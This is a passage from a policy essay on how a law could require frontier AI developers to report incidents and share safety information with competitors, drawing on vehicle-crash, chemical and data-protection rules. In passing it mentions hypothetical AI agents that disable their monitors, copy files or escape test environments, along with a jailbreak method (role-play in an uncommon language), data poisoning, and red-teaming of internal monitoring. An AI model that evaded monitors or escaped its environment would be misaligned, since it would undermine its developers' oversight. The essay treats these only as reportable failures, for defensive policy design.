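The legal entity that develops the model is a more practical choice. It can sign contracts, own assets and pay fines, and its directors are closer to the work. NHTSA's order applies at this level and binds only the companies the agency has named and served, of which there were 106 in May 2026. The service list in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) names Audi and Bentley separately, although both belong to Volkswagen. Each company on such a list knows it has a duty, but a new subsidiary has none until the agency adds it.

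A developer could exploit an entity-level rule by moving its testers into a sister company, whose staff would find the flaws while the developer claimed to know nothing. The statute can prevent this by treating the developer as knowing whatever any affiliate knows about its models, while keeping the duty to report with the developer. It can also make the parent company liable if the developer fails to report or cannot pay.

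Two unrelated companies sometimes see the same event. NHTSA's order binds both the manufacturer of an automated vehicle or its driving system and the company operating the vehicle. Earlier versions of the order required each to report the same crash. Since June 2025, one report has been enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company must still report or make sure that another has.

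This and other changes, such as no longer requiring reports of many minor crashes or monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, cut the estimated burden from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA warns on its crash-data page that some crashes may still appear more than once.

The same arrangement would suit a developer and a cloud company that hosts its model. The developer may have the model's reasoning and the host may have the network traffic, so a report from only one of them could leave out part of what happened. NHTSA encourages a company filing a second report on the same incident to cite the first report's number. If AI companies did the same, competitors would know that both reports described the same escape.

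### Laboratories and teams

The people who understand an event usually work in a laboratory, but a court often can't fine the laboratory because it is only part of a company. American chemical law has the same problem with factories. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of toxic chemicals that industrial sites release, makes the site the reporting unit and holds its owner and operator liable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* (2021), if the owner and operator are different companies, only one has to file, but both are liable if neither does. The site must also keep its supporting records available to inspectors for three years.

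The rule defines a facility in a way that blocks some obvious ways to avoid reporting. Adjacent plants count as one facility if the same company controls them, even through subsidiaries. A facility needs the equivalent of ten full-time employees to be covered, and contract workers' hours count, so a plant with six full-time employees and five full-time contractors has eleven. The February 2026 text of *Covered facilities for toxic chemical release reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still includes the ten-employee test, although the rule can now also cover facilities that don't meet it.

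Quantities are easier to divide between facilities. A facility generally has to report a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A company that processes 20,000 pounds at each of two distant plants therefore reports nothing, though it would have to report if it processed all 40,000 pounds at one plant.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate how much such thresholds distort the public record. She found that up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases may have come from facilities that no longer had to report. Rankings that divided facilities into four groups by performance could be wrong up to 45% of the time. These are upper estimates, and they don't show that companies deliberately evaded the rule. The public would also be misled if a plant honestly cut its use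 of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 and disappeared from the data.

Companies may also move the activity abroad. Tang, an economist at the Australian National University, found that American imports of a product shifted significantly towards poorer countries after the register listed its industry or chemicals. This is consistent with companies moving dirty production overseas, though trade figures alone can't show that the same companies moved. An AI laboratory could move risky tests abroad more easily than a chemical company could move a plant, because it could give a foreign subsidiary or contractor remote access to the model. A disclosure law should therefore cover what people know about a developer's models, wherever they work.

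A duty on the laboratory would be fairly easy to run, because the head of the laboratory could sign the disclosures and the staff would already know where the logs are. But the company could exempt work from the duty by calling a research group a product group. To prevent this, the law would have to define the laboratory by what its people do, such as training or testing frontier models, rather than by its name.

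A team is even easier to reorganise. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and any duty assigned to that team would have ended with it. If every team owed its own duty, the red, security and product teams might each report the same event, or each might assume that another had. Every team would also need training and access to a lawyer, and a junior manager could end up signing a statement with legal consequences for the whole company.

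What teams know should still affect when the reporting deadline starts to run, because they often recognise a danger first. The law can count their knowledge as the company's without making them sign the report or pay penalties. This gives the company a reason to make sure its engineers can quickly alert whoever files the report.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein, an outside evaluator from the research non-profit METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Until an evaluator shares such findings with a developer, the developer can truthfully say that its own employees don't know about them.

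The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with a similar relationship, between a controller, which is a company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that becomes aware of a data breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator. European regulators' guidance treats the controller as aware once the processor has told it.

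This gives each company its own deadline, and is fairer to the controller than treating it as knowing everything its processor knows. But a slow processor still delays the report to the regulator. If the contractor in the earlier example took until day 12 to tell the developer, the developer could report as late as day 15 and still meet a 72-hour deadline. The contractor might have broken its duty, but the meaning of "undue delay" is open to dispute. A fixed limit for contractors, such as the three days suggested above for reviewing logs, would be easier to enforce.

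Contractors also have reasons to report what their clients want to hear. In Massachusetts, a company responsible for a toxic spill must hire a licensed contractor to score its severity. In *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, Marion and West (2023) found an unusual concentration of scores just below the thresholds that determine how closely the government oversees the site. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has the same reason to describe an escape as a harmless quirk of the test. The spill data don't show how common this would be in AI, where evaluators also have reputations to protect, but they are a good reason not to make the duty to report depend solely on a paid evaluator's severity score.

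A contractor could send its full finding to its client, the developer, and at the same time send the clearing house a short notice with the date and the model's name. That would make it hard for the developer to claim it had heard nothing. If the developer did not file a report in time, the clearing house would know whom to ask. The contractor would sign only for what it had found, and the developer would remain responsible for working out the cause and warning competitors.

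This duty would have to override confidentiality clauses, or developers could forbid the notice by contract. Developers might also divide a test among several contractors so that none of them understood the whole result. The law could require the developer to combine and review the results, but enforcing that would need access to the contracts and logs. Small evaluators would also need a simple form, because having to hire lawyers could drive them out of the work.

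An evaluator that tests several developers' models may also discover that they share a flaw before any of its clients do. It shouldn't pass one client's secrets directly to another, but it could report the flaw to the clearing house, which could warn all the affected companies without naming the one whose model first revealed it.

### The officer who signs

Naming an officer gives a regulator a contact and makes it harder for departments to blame one another. The 2021 crash order's service list includes Apple's general counsel, Aurora's vice president of safety and the director of Ford's automotive safety office. For some companies it gives only a job title. The order binds the companies, not these officials personally.

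The chemical-reporting rule defines a senior management official as someone who manages the people completing the report, or who runs environmental programmes for the site or its corporate owner. A frontier developer's equivalent could be its head of safety or security. The official should have enough authority to get information from other departments, and enough technical knowledge to notice when the information makes no sense.

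The disclosure deadline should not depend only on when the officer learns of an event, because colleagues could then avoid it by not telling the officer. The officer's signature should confirm that the company has asked its teams and contractors about reportable events, reviewed its logs and disclosed what it found. An officer who knowingly signed a false statement could face a personal penalty, while the company remained liable for honest mistakes.

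Routine reports need not cost much. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours and $253 of labour: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. The agency kept these estimates after some commenters questioned them. They cover only preparing and sending the report, so an AI developer that had to search thousands of logs to reconstruct a two-day escape would spend far more on the investigation.

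Officers could also have to sign a statement in months when there was nothing to report. NHTSA dropped this requirement to save time, which was reasonable with more than a hundred companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count at most ten American companies at the AI frontier, which together would file no more than 120 statements a year. That seems like little paperwork for being able to tell whether a company that reported nothing had looked for anything to report.

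A workable rule could therefore place the duty on the developer's legal entity, with its parent liable as a backup. The disclosure deadline would start when an employee or affiliate learned relevant information about the developer's models. Contractors would have their own short deadline, and a named officer would sign the disclosure.

### Models used only inside the company

The level at which a rule counts events can decide whether a report is due. Suppose a developer must report a jailbreak after it succeeds in more than 100 conversations. The company deploys one model in three products, and the jailbreak succeeds in 60 conversations in each. The company must report if the law counts by model, because the total is 180, but not if it counts each deployment separately.

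Chemical regulators have faced the same choice. For some groups of related chemicals, the American register adds the members together before applying the threshold. The rules for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, were looser. According to EWG (2021), an American environmental campaign group, a facility could ignore any PFAS that made up less than 1% of a mixture, even though the reporting threshold was only 100 pounds. Under the rules as EWG described them, a facility with 100,000 pounds of a mixture containing five PFAS at 0.9% each could leave out all 4,500 pounds of PFAS. EWG did not show how many companies had used the exemption.

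An AI rule should require developers to count events across all uses of a model and its close variants, then break the report down by deployment. The total shows how widespread a problem is. A model might fail only when it has access to a web browser or the company's code, so the breakdown helps a competitor see whether its own product is at risk.

Deployments inside the developer need particular attention because no customer can complain about them. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models as those that do privileged work within a laboratory, such as writing training code, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining the company's infrastructure. The definition includes models that the public can also use, since the same model may answer customers' questions with few permissions and edit the next model's training code with many. A law that counted only the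 public release as deployment would miss the riskier internal use, and one that exempted internal models until their release would miss a model that escaped before then.

Existing rules cover some internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to describe how they use a model, including to develop and oversee other models. But neither specifies exactly what information about internal use a developer should disclose.

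Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access. They propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They don't propose a duty to tell competitors, but the same questions would help a developer describe an internal failure. For example, a report that an agent disabled its monitor is more useful if readers know the agent had been working alone for nine hours.

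The rule also needs to define carefully when the reporting clock starts, because an automated monitor may be the only thing that detects an incident. NHTSA counts data from a vehicle as notice of a crash even if no human has confirmed it. If an AI agent starts copying files at three in the morning, an alert from the monitoring system should also start the clock. Developers would need to tune their monitors well, because if every false alarm counted, they would have a reason to make the monitors less sensitive.

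### Who may see a competitor's warning

The duty to report should apply widely across a company, but only a few people there should see a competitor's warning. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and also competes with it. A warning from a third developer might help Google's security engineers fix a model, but its investment staff don't need to read it. If warnings went to the whole corporate group, they would be more likely to reach those staff.

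Investment banks have a similar problem when their advisers learn of a planned takeover while their traders deal in the same shares. They put an information barrier between the two groups, with separate files, restricted access and a compliance department that decides who may cross it. American insider-trading rules give a firm a defence if the person who made a trade didn't know the secret and the firm had reasonable policies to prevent its misuse. A sharing law needs a similar exception to the rule that a company knows what its employees know. Otherwise a warning to the safety team would legally count as known to the product team, and the company could not prove that it had respected the use limit.

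An AI developer could send all incoming warnings to a small security team. The team would test whether the company's own models had the flaw and record who saw the details. If a fix were needed, it would tell other engineers what to block or change, without naming the competitor or passing on unnecessary details. People who saw commercially useful information could stay off related product work for a few months.

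The arrangement is harder to run in an AI lab than in a bank. Fixing a flaw may mean training the model on examples of it, so the training team has to see some of those examples. In a small company, the person who repairs the safeguards may also design the next model, and the company might refuse a useful warning rather than keep that person off product work for three months. The desk should remove the source's business details first, so that only the most revealing warnings require time away from product work.

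The barrier also has to apply to the company's AI agents. A coding agent that can search every internal document could find a competitor's warning and use it to answer a product engineer's question, without any person breaking the rules. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed disclosures about safeguards could also help misaligned models evade them. Companies should therefore keep warnings out of general search indexes and training data, and the only agents with access should be those the security desk uses.

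A company that receives a warning shouldn't automatically have to send it out again. NHTSA's order avoids this repetition by excluding crashes that a company learned about solely from another company's report, unless it has something materially new to add. If an AI developer were warned about a jailbreak and found that it worked on its own model, that finding would count as new. The security desk would then pass the finding to the officer who signs the company's reports, and the reporting period would start when the test succeeded.

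## What information must be shared

The officer who signs a company's disclosures needs to know what to put in them. A statute that requires "safety information" without defining the term could cover anything from the date of a break-in to a copy of the model that carried it out. Some of that information would help competitors protect their users, some would mainly help them catch up commercially, and some would be dangerous if it leaked.

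The table puts nine kinds of information in rough order of commercial sensitivity, starting with the least sensitive.

| Information | Safety use for a competitor | Help in catching up | Use to an attacker if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident facts: what happened, when and to whom | Check for the same failure | Almost none | Learn which company is weak |
| Attack indicators, such as an attacker's internet addresses | Block the same attacker | Almost none | Learn that the company has noticed, and change methods |
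| Vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks | Test and repair its own models | Very little | Exploit every model not yet repaired |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Look for the same ability in its own models | Learn how strong a rival's model is | Choose which model to steal or misuse |
| Safeguards and safety methods | Adopt them | Make its product more reliable without paying for the research | Look for ways around the safeguards |
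| Details of internal deployment | Compare how it supervises its own agents | Copy ways of automating research | Find agents that nobody is watching |
| Training plans | Prepare tests and defences | Time its own releases and estimate a rival's costs | Choose when and where to attack |
| Research findings | Avoid methods that proved unsafe | Build a stronger model for less money | Build or adapt a dangerous model |
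| Access to the model | Test it directly | Train its own model on the answers | Misuse it or, with a full copy, remove its safeguards |

Information can be dangerous to disclose even when it has little commercial value. A working jailbreak is worth almost nothing to a rival's product team, but a criminal could use it immediately. A training plan would be valuable to a rival, though most criminals could do nothing with it. A law therefore needs separate rules for commercial secrets and dangerous details, because protecting only what companies consider commercially sensitive would leave jailbreaks exposed.

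Companies might also avoid sharing information about attacks by calling it commercially sensitive. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden sabotage of AI models, proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security rule this out for attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. That seems right, because a poisoned dataset endangers everyone who downloads it, and a warning can name the dataset without revealing how the developer used it.

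The kinds of information near the top of the table also have the most support. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security. The description they ranked covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, but doesn't mention training plans or research on making models stronger. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but they don't list information sharing among the recommendations that would benefit its business.

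### When safety research improves the product

Safeguards and safety methods are the hardest category in the table to write a rule for, because a method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

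*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as one of its examples. It examines rival states, mainly the United States and China, and identifies four risks of cooperating on safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Competing companies face the same risks, though they probably have less to fear from sabotage and more from lost sales.

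Disclosing testing methods can reveal as much as disclosing training methods. For example, telling a model to think step by step improves its answers on many tasks. Evaluators use such instructions to find the most a model can do, and some developers have built the same instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also helps anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress.

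Bucknall and colleagues consider it safer to cooperate on shared procedures and on ways of verifying claims about AI systems, because this work mostly records or confirms what the parties already know. For companies, this suggests starting with how to describe an incident or set up a test before asking for the results of particular tests.

A safety method can sometimes be shared separately from the technology it protects. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. AI research is often harder to share this way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warned that ideas, results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

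### Four questions to ask

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes sorting information that would be useful to share by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Under this proposal, information that meets neither condition should be shared, information that meets either should be withheld for now, and unclear cases should be decided individually.

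Thurnherr wrote for the British and American government institutes that test AI models, which were deciding what to tell similar institutes abroad. Thurnherr judged definitions of an AI incident and testing standards safe to share, and considered detailed testing methods a grey area. Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, pre-release test results and access to unreleased models needed the most trust.

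The risk of a leak can't be the deciding factor in what developers must share with each other. A foreign institute can usually manage without the details of a jailbreak, but a company whose model has the same flaw needs them to fix it. The test for required sharing should therefore start with what the recipient would do with the information.

1. What would a competitor's safety or security staff do with the information? If nobody can name an action, the law shouldn't require disclosure.
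2. What is the least detailed version that would let them do it?
3. Would that version help a competitor build a stronger or cheaper model if it ignored the use limit? If so, send it to a government or clearing house instead, or wait until it has lost its commercial value.
4. What could an attacker do with it, and for how long? If the danger is serious, send it only to companies that need it for a repair, at least until they have made the repair.

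Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that works on its own model and on three competitors' models. The competitors' security staff would need perhaps 20 working prompts to test the jailbreak, block it and train their models to resist it. With only a description such as "role-play in an uncommon language gets past the filter", they would have to guess the prompts. They don't need the model's answers. The prompts reveal hardly anything about how to build a model, but a criminal could use them on any of the four products that hasn't been fixed. The prompts should go quickly to the security staff of the three competitors. Other developers can receive the description and ask for the prompts if their own tests show a similar weakness. Thurnherr's rule, applied strictly, would withhold the prompts from everyone.

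The answer is different for a new method of alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developer intends. Suppose the method reduces deception from 8% to 4% of test conversations and also raises the model's coding score. Competitors would want to retrain their models with it, and they would need the full recipe, including the data and how the training rewards answers. An attacker would gain little from the recipe. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing an alignment practice generally doesn't reveal a specific weakness, whereas describing a safeguard can show people how to evade it.

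But the recipe would also give competitors a better coding product, so the law shouldn't force the developer to hand it over. It could instead require the developer to disclose only that the old method left the model deceiving people in 8% of test conversations, and to share the test that showed this. Competitors that train their models in a similar way could then check for the same problem.

If a safety method could prevent a disaster, a regulator might need the power to order its disclosure and make the recipients pay for it. Such orders should be rare exceptions, because a developer that had to give away every safety method would have less reason to invent the next one.

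The third item is a capability score on an unreleased model. Suppose the model scores 70% on a test of breaking into computer systems, and the developer's current product scores 35%. A competitor's safety staff could use the name of the test and the fact that scores had jumped to decide when to test their own models again, but they would have little use for the exact score. The competitor's executives would learn that a much stronger product was coming, and might respond by speeding up their own development.

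The developer should give the exact score to a government before release and to competitors afterwards. Until release, competitors could receive a broad band, such as "above the level at which we add safeguards". The Open Skies Treaty used a similar compromise, letting countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. If the model has found flaws in software that competitors use, the developer should report them at once as vulnerabilities.

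Companies sometimes publish such scores. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing the model. But companies choose which scores to publish, and one that is behind its competitors may be less willing to do so.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. This category can include information about who is attacking and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

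These categories cover the top four rows of the table fairly well. They don't clearly cover organisational failures, such as a reviewer approving a test environment without checking its network access. They also don't name safety methods, although the Frontier Model Forum lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things its members have shared. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so the material would reach the technical teams who could act on it.

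Even a narrow scope can be interpreted broadly. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy American models by distillation. This could count as a threat, since the copying breaks the companies' terms of service and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies are also protecting their commercial lead, and a legal duty with the same wording could require developers to help one another do so.

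Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes. Five are defensive: detecting threats, monitoring systems, finding weaknesses in their own systems, preparing for incidents and strengthening safeguards. They may also use it to evaluate models, write internal safety guidance and do safety research. The ninth purpose, "safe development of models", includes generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps.

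The Forum's brief attaches phrases such as "for safety and security purposes only" to several of these uses, but describes no way of checking that members follow these restrictions. Some checking is possible when the shared material is a file, because a company can record who opens it. The sender can also plant a few distinctive phrases in a dataset and later test whether a competitor's model has learned them. That could show that the competitor trained on the dataset, but not whether it did so to close a safety gap, which is allowed, or to improve a product, which isn't.

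Ideas are much harder to trace. Suppose an engineer reads that a rival's model became better at hacking after a certain kind of training, and six months later her company tries something similar. She may have remembered the warning, or a colleague who never saw it may have had the same idea. Dated research notes could help a company show that it was already working on the idea, but few companies record every early idea.

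In the 1980s, computer makers wanted to copy the basic software in IBM's personal computers without infringing its copyright. Phoenix Technologies had one group study IBM's code and write a description of what it did. Another group, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. An AI company could separate its staff in a similar way, but the description would still pass on any valuable idea it contained.

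Limits on use are still worth having. They stop managers from openly telling staff to exploit a warning, and they give an employee who sees it happen a clear breach to report. A court could also act on an email that gives such an order. But these limits don't reliably protect an idea once a competitor's researchers have read it, so the test above assumes that the recipient ignores them.

### What published proposals would disclose

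The most detailed proposals concern disclosure to the public, governments and trusted outsiders rather than to other developers, but they do consider what sharing each item of information would give away.

Charnock and colleagues divide information about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under capabilities, a developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of coding and AI research, and what share of its internal computing they use. Under safety measures, it would describe its monitoring and how it had tried to defeat that monitoring. Under governance, it would list prohibited uses, such as a model changing its own weights. The developer would update the report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

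If companies can't disclose everything, the paper would put four items first:

- the worrying behaviours they monitor for, and how they plan to respond
- the ways in which internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safety measures on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

The paper considers the risks of sharing these four minimal. That's easy to accept for the list of worrying behaviours, which competitors could compare with their own. The share of human-reviewed changes seems more sensitive. If it fell from 90% to 30% in three months, competitors might conclude that AI was now doing much of the company's research, and hurry to automate their own. The paper recognises a similar danger in computing figures, and suggests disclosing them in a normalised form or confidentially. The review figure should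 likewise go only to regulators, while competitors hear about failures that human review missed.

The paper also warns that publishing governance details could make a company less willing to examine itself, because it would have to disclose whatever it found. Companies might cite a competitor's weaker practices to justify their own. A duty to share would make such comparisons easier.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a developer could disclose before training a frontier model: the dates of the training run, the computing power it will use, the training data, the expected capabilities and risks, the plan for monitoring them, the location and size of the data centre, the security measures, and who will test the model with what resources. Companies already have all of this information, so preparing it should cost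 little compared with the training run.

Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to object to naming their testers, since they usually do so after training. Disclosing dates, computing power and expected capabilities could reveal a company's costs and its next release. Full security details should go only to trusted bodies, such as the company's home government. For commercially sensitive items, Belfield would weigh the harm against the public benefit case by case.

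One advantage of the list is that reviewers can check its items against one another. A developer that reports an enormous training run but expects only a mediocre model should face questions. However, competitors can also use the items to estimate figures that a developer didn't disclose. Suppose a company discloses that it will train a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $432 million. Anyone who knows the chips can estimate both figures. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a disclosure reveals when combined with earlier ones.

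Most training plans do not meet the test for sharing with competitors, because competitors' safety staff have little use for a start date. If a company discovered halfway through training that its data was poisoned, that discovery would meet the test, and the company could warn others without mentioning its training schedule.

### Lists, redactions and raw data

Lawmakers can use either a closed list or a general standard to define what companies must share. A closed list might include jailbreaks, stolen weights, poisoned data and escapes from test environments. Engineers would know what to report, and a regulator could easily show that a company had failed to report something. But lists become outdated. One written in early 2023 would probably have included jailbreaks but not agents that switch off their monitors.

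A general standard might require a developer to disclose anything that a competitor would reasonably need to prevent serious harm. It would cover new dangers, but a developer often doesn't know what its competitors need. A developer with a cautious legal department might report everything while another developer reports almost nothing, and both could defend their interpretation of the standard.

A list with a narrow general clause would work better. Developers would always report the listed items, plus any other flaw they had confirmed in their own model and had good reason to think other developers' models shared. The regulator could update the list each year. The rules on incident reporting should define how serious an event must be to count as a listed item.

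The law also has to let developers remove sensitive passages from documents before sharing them. California's SB 53 lets large developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

American chemical-reporting law lets a factory keep a chemical's exact name secret, but the factory must publish a more general name, give the Environmental Protection Agency the real one, and explain why it should stay secret. Members of the public can ask the agency to review the secrecy claim. In a medical emergency, a doctor or nurse can get the real name at once and sign a confidentiality agreement later. An AI law could give the same right to a security engineer whose company is under attack.

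It matters who reviews the redactions. The company knows which details are valuable, but it may also want to hide embarrassing ones. Competitors can't review them, because the redactions are meant to keep that information from them. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to be open about their safety measures except where this would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield). The commitment is voluntary, so in practice each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. Charnock and colleagues would also let the laboratories choose between public and private disclosure until the risks are clearer. That's workable for voluntary reports, but if a warning were compulsory, a company could use the same freedom to leave out the important information.

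An independent technical reviewer, perhaps at the clearing house, could instead decide what the developer may redact. The developer would send the full warning to the reviewer and the redacted version to competitors at the same time, so that a dispute wouldn't delay the warning. The reviewer would then have a few days to restore anything that wasn't a real secret. If a real secret was essential to the repair, the developer would have to supply a substitute. For example, it could withhold the design of its filter but provide prompts that get past the filter.

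Companies also need to know whether to send raw data or a summary. A summary is quick to read but hard to verify, and its author can leave out embarrassing details. Raw logs let a competitor's engineers reach their own conclusions, but the logs can also contain customers' conversations, passwords and thousands of the model's answers. A competitor could train its own model on 40,000 answers, so sharing the logs might give it the material that developers accuse others of copying.

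In most cases, a short, structured account of the failure with a few examples would be enough. It would include the affected model and version, a description of the failure and the conditions in which it occurred, a note on whether a fix exists, and the fewest prompts or log entries someone else would need to reproduce the problem. The developer should keep the full logs so that a reviewer can check the examples against them.

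### Too much noise, too little substance

A disclosure rule with a badly drafted scope can give recipients too many useless warnings or too little information to act on. The Frontier Model Forum describes the first problem as information without context, priorities or clear relevance to the recipient. It attributes both problems to vague mandates, and adds that useful information may not reach anyone if no one is assigned to receive it.

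Suppose a company receives 600 warnings a month and spends 20 minutes sorting each one, for a total of 200 hours. If only 12 warnings lead to a change, the company spends almost 17 hours sorting for each useful warning, and its engineers will probably start to skim. Other signs of noise are repeated reports of the same flaw, warnings about products the recipient doesn't have, and more reports without more repairs.

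Disclosures with too little substance are harder to notice because they can look complete. Stelling and colleagues criticised one company's published framework for saying that the company "may" or would "aim to" share information, without making any precise commitment. A warning can be just as vague. For example, it might say that "a model displayed unexpected behaviour under certain conditions and the company has taken appropriate steps", which could be true but would give engineers nothing to test. It's also a bad sign if warnings contain only what the company has already published, or if every warning describes a problem the company has already solved.

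Both problems can occur together, since a company that fears being penalised for not reporting and sued for what it reveals has good reason to send many reports with little in them. Such a company would appear to comply well if the regulator only counted reports. The clearing house could instead ask recipients whether they reproduced each problem and whether they changed anything because of it. If recipients can't reproduce most of a developer's warnings, the reviewer should compare a sample with the original logs. If they can reproduce them but rarely need to act, the regulator should shorten the list of what must be reported. Some useful warnings will lead to no change because the recipient's model proves safe, so the regulator shouldn't set targets for how many warnings are reproduced or acted on.

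## How the information reaches competitors

To get a warning to competitors, a law can require them to deal with one another directly, let a regulator use one company's data for another's benefit, leave the exchange to an industry body, or make a government agency the intermediary. All four routes have working precedents outside AI.

| Route | Precedent | Who pays | Who hides the source | How fast |
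|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange under law | EU chemical registration | Companies that need a study split its cost | Normally nobody, though a company can act through a representative | Weeks to months |
| Reliance through a regulator | US pesticide registration | The later applicant pays the earlier one | Nobody, since the applicant has to know whom to pay | Ten years for a new ingredient, unless the owner agrees sooner |
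| Industry club | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Members, through dues | Nobody inside the club, but outsiders see little | Days to months |
| Government feed | US Automated Indicator Sharing | Taxpayers | The agency | Almost immediately |

### Chemical companies that must share their tests

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually known as REACH, requires companies that make or import a chemical above a certain quantity to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Companies registering the same chemical agree on a lead registrant, which submits the evidence on the chemical's hazards for all of them. Each company then files its own business details, such as how it makes and uses the chemical. The duty to register applies to each legal entity, so two subsidiaries of one group that make the same chemical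 must each register it.

The law's data-sharing chapters, in *Objectives and general rules* (2015), apply when a newcomer wants to sell a chemical that others have already registered. The newcomer first asks the agency whether anyone registered the chemical in the past 12 years. If so, the agency gives each side the other's name and address. The newcomer must request the results of any vertebrate animal tests it needs, because the law forbids repeating them, and it may request other studies. The two sides then negotiate a price, and the owner lets the newcomer cite the full study.

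If the newcomer and the earlier registrant haven't agreed after a month, the newcomer can ask the agency for permission to cite the data, and the agency has another month to grant it. The agency can ask for proof that the newcomer has paid a share of the cost. The earlier registrant can also have the newcomer's waiting period extended by four months. A dispute can therefore delay a product by about six months beyond the normal wait.

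For chemicals already on the market when the law took effect, companies exchanged studies in forums that ran until June 2018. A company that refused to share an animal study, or to prove what the study had cost, could not register the chemical until it complied. For a company with customers waiting, that is probably a bigger threat than a fine. The rule for other studies was weaker. If a company refused to share one, the other companies proceeded as if the study didn't exist.

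Companies share costs equally if they can't agree on another formula. Suppose three companies pay €40,000 each for a €120,000 study. When a fourth joins, each share falls to €30,000, so the newcomer pays that and the others each get €10,000 back. No company has to pay for data it doesn't need for its own registration. After 12 years, others can use the study summaries freely.

The refund became standard in these agreements only with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016). The Commission had concluded from the registration deadlines of 2010 and 2013 that data sharing was falling short of expectations, and that small and medium-sized companies suffered most. The regulation requires companies to list the cost of each study and justify their administrative charges, which suggests that newcomers had been paying bills they couldn't check.

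A company can submit its hazard data separately if joint submission would be disproportionately expensive, if it would reveal information the company considers commercially sensitive and cause substantial commercial harm, or if the company disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data. It must explain its reasons, and since 2016 its data has remained part of the same overall registration. A company that opts out must still share animal tests.

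Companies that don't want rivals to know they are interested in a chemical can appoint a representative, whose name the agency gives out instead of theirs. They can also hire a trustee to handle confidential data. For example, two companies may need to find out whether their products are the same substance without showing each other the impurities, which could reveal their manufacturing methods. Both send their analyses to the trustee, who compares them and reports only whether they match.

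A trustee could similarly run one AI developer's jailbreaks on a competitor's model and tell the competitor which ones worked. The competitor would need to see only those prompts, and the first developer would learn nothing about the competitor's defences.

The rest of REACH is harder to copy. Benzene is equally toxic whoever makes it, so one study can serve every manufacturer, but a test of one AI model may reveal little about another. The closest equivalents to a shared chemical are things that several developers use, such as a public dataset or a piece of open-source software. The ban on repeating animal tests also has a rough parallel, because some AI tests are risky. If an evaluation produces dangerous biological instructions, there is a case for making the developer share what it learned so that other developers don't produce the same instructions. Sharing would have to be much faster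 than under REACH, however. Chemical companies share data before they sell a product and can wait months for it, but a developer whose model is under attack can't wait that long.

### Paying to rely on a rival's pesticide data

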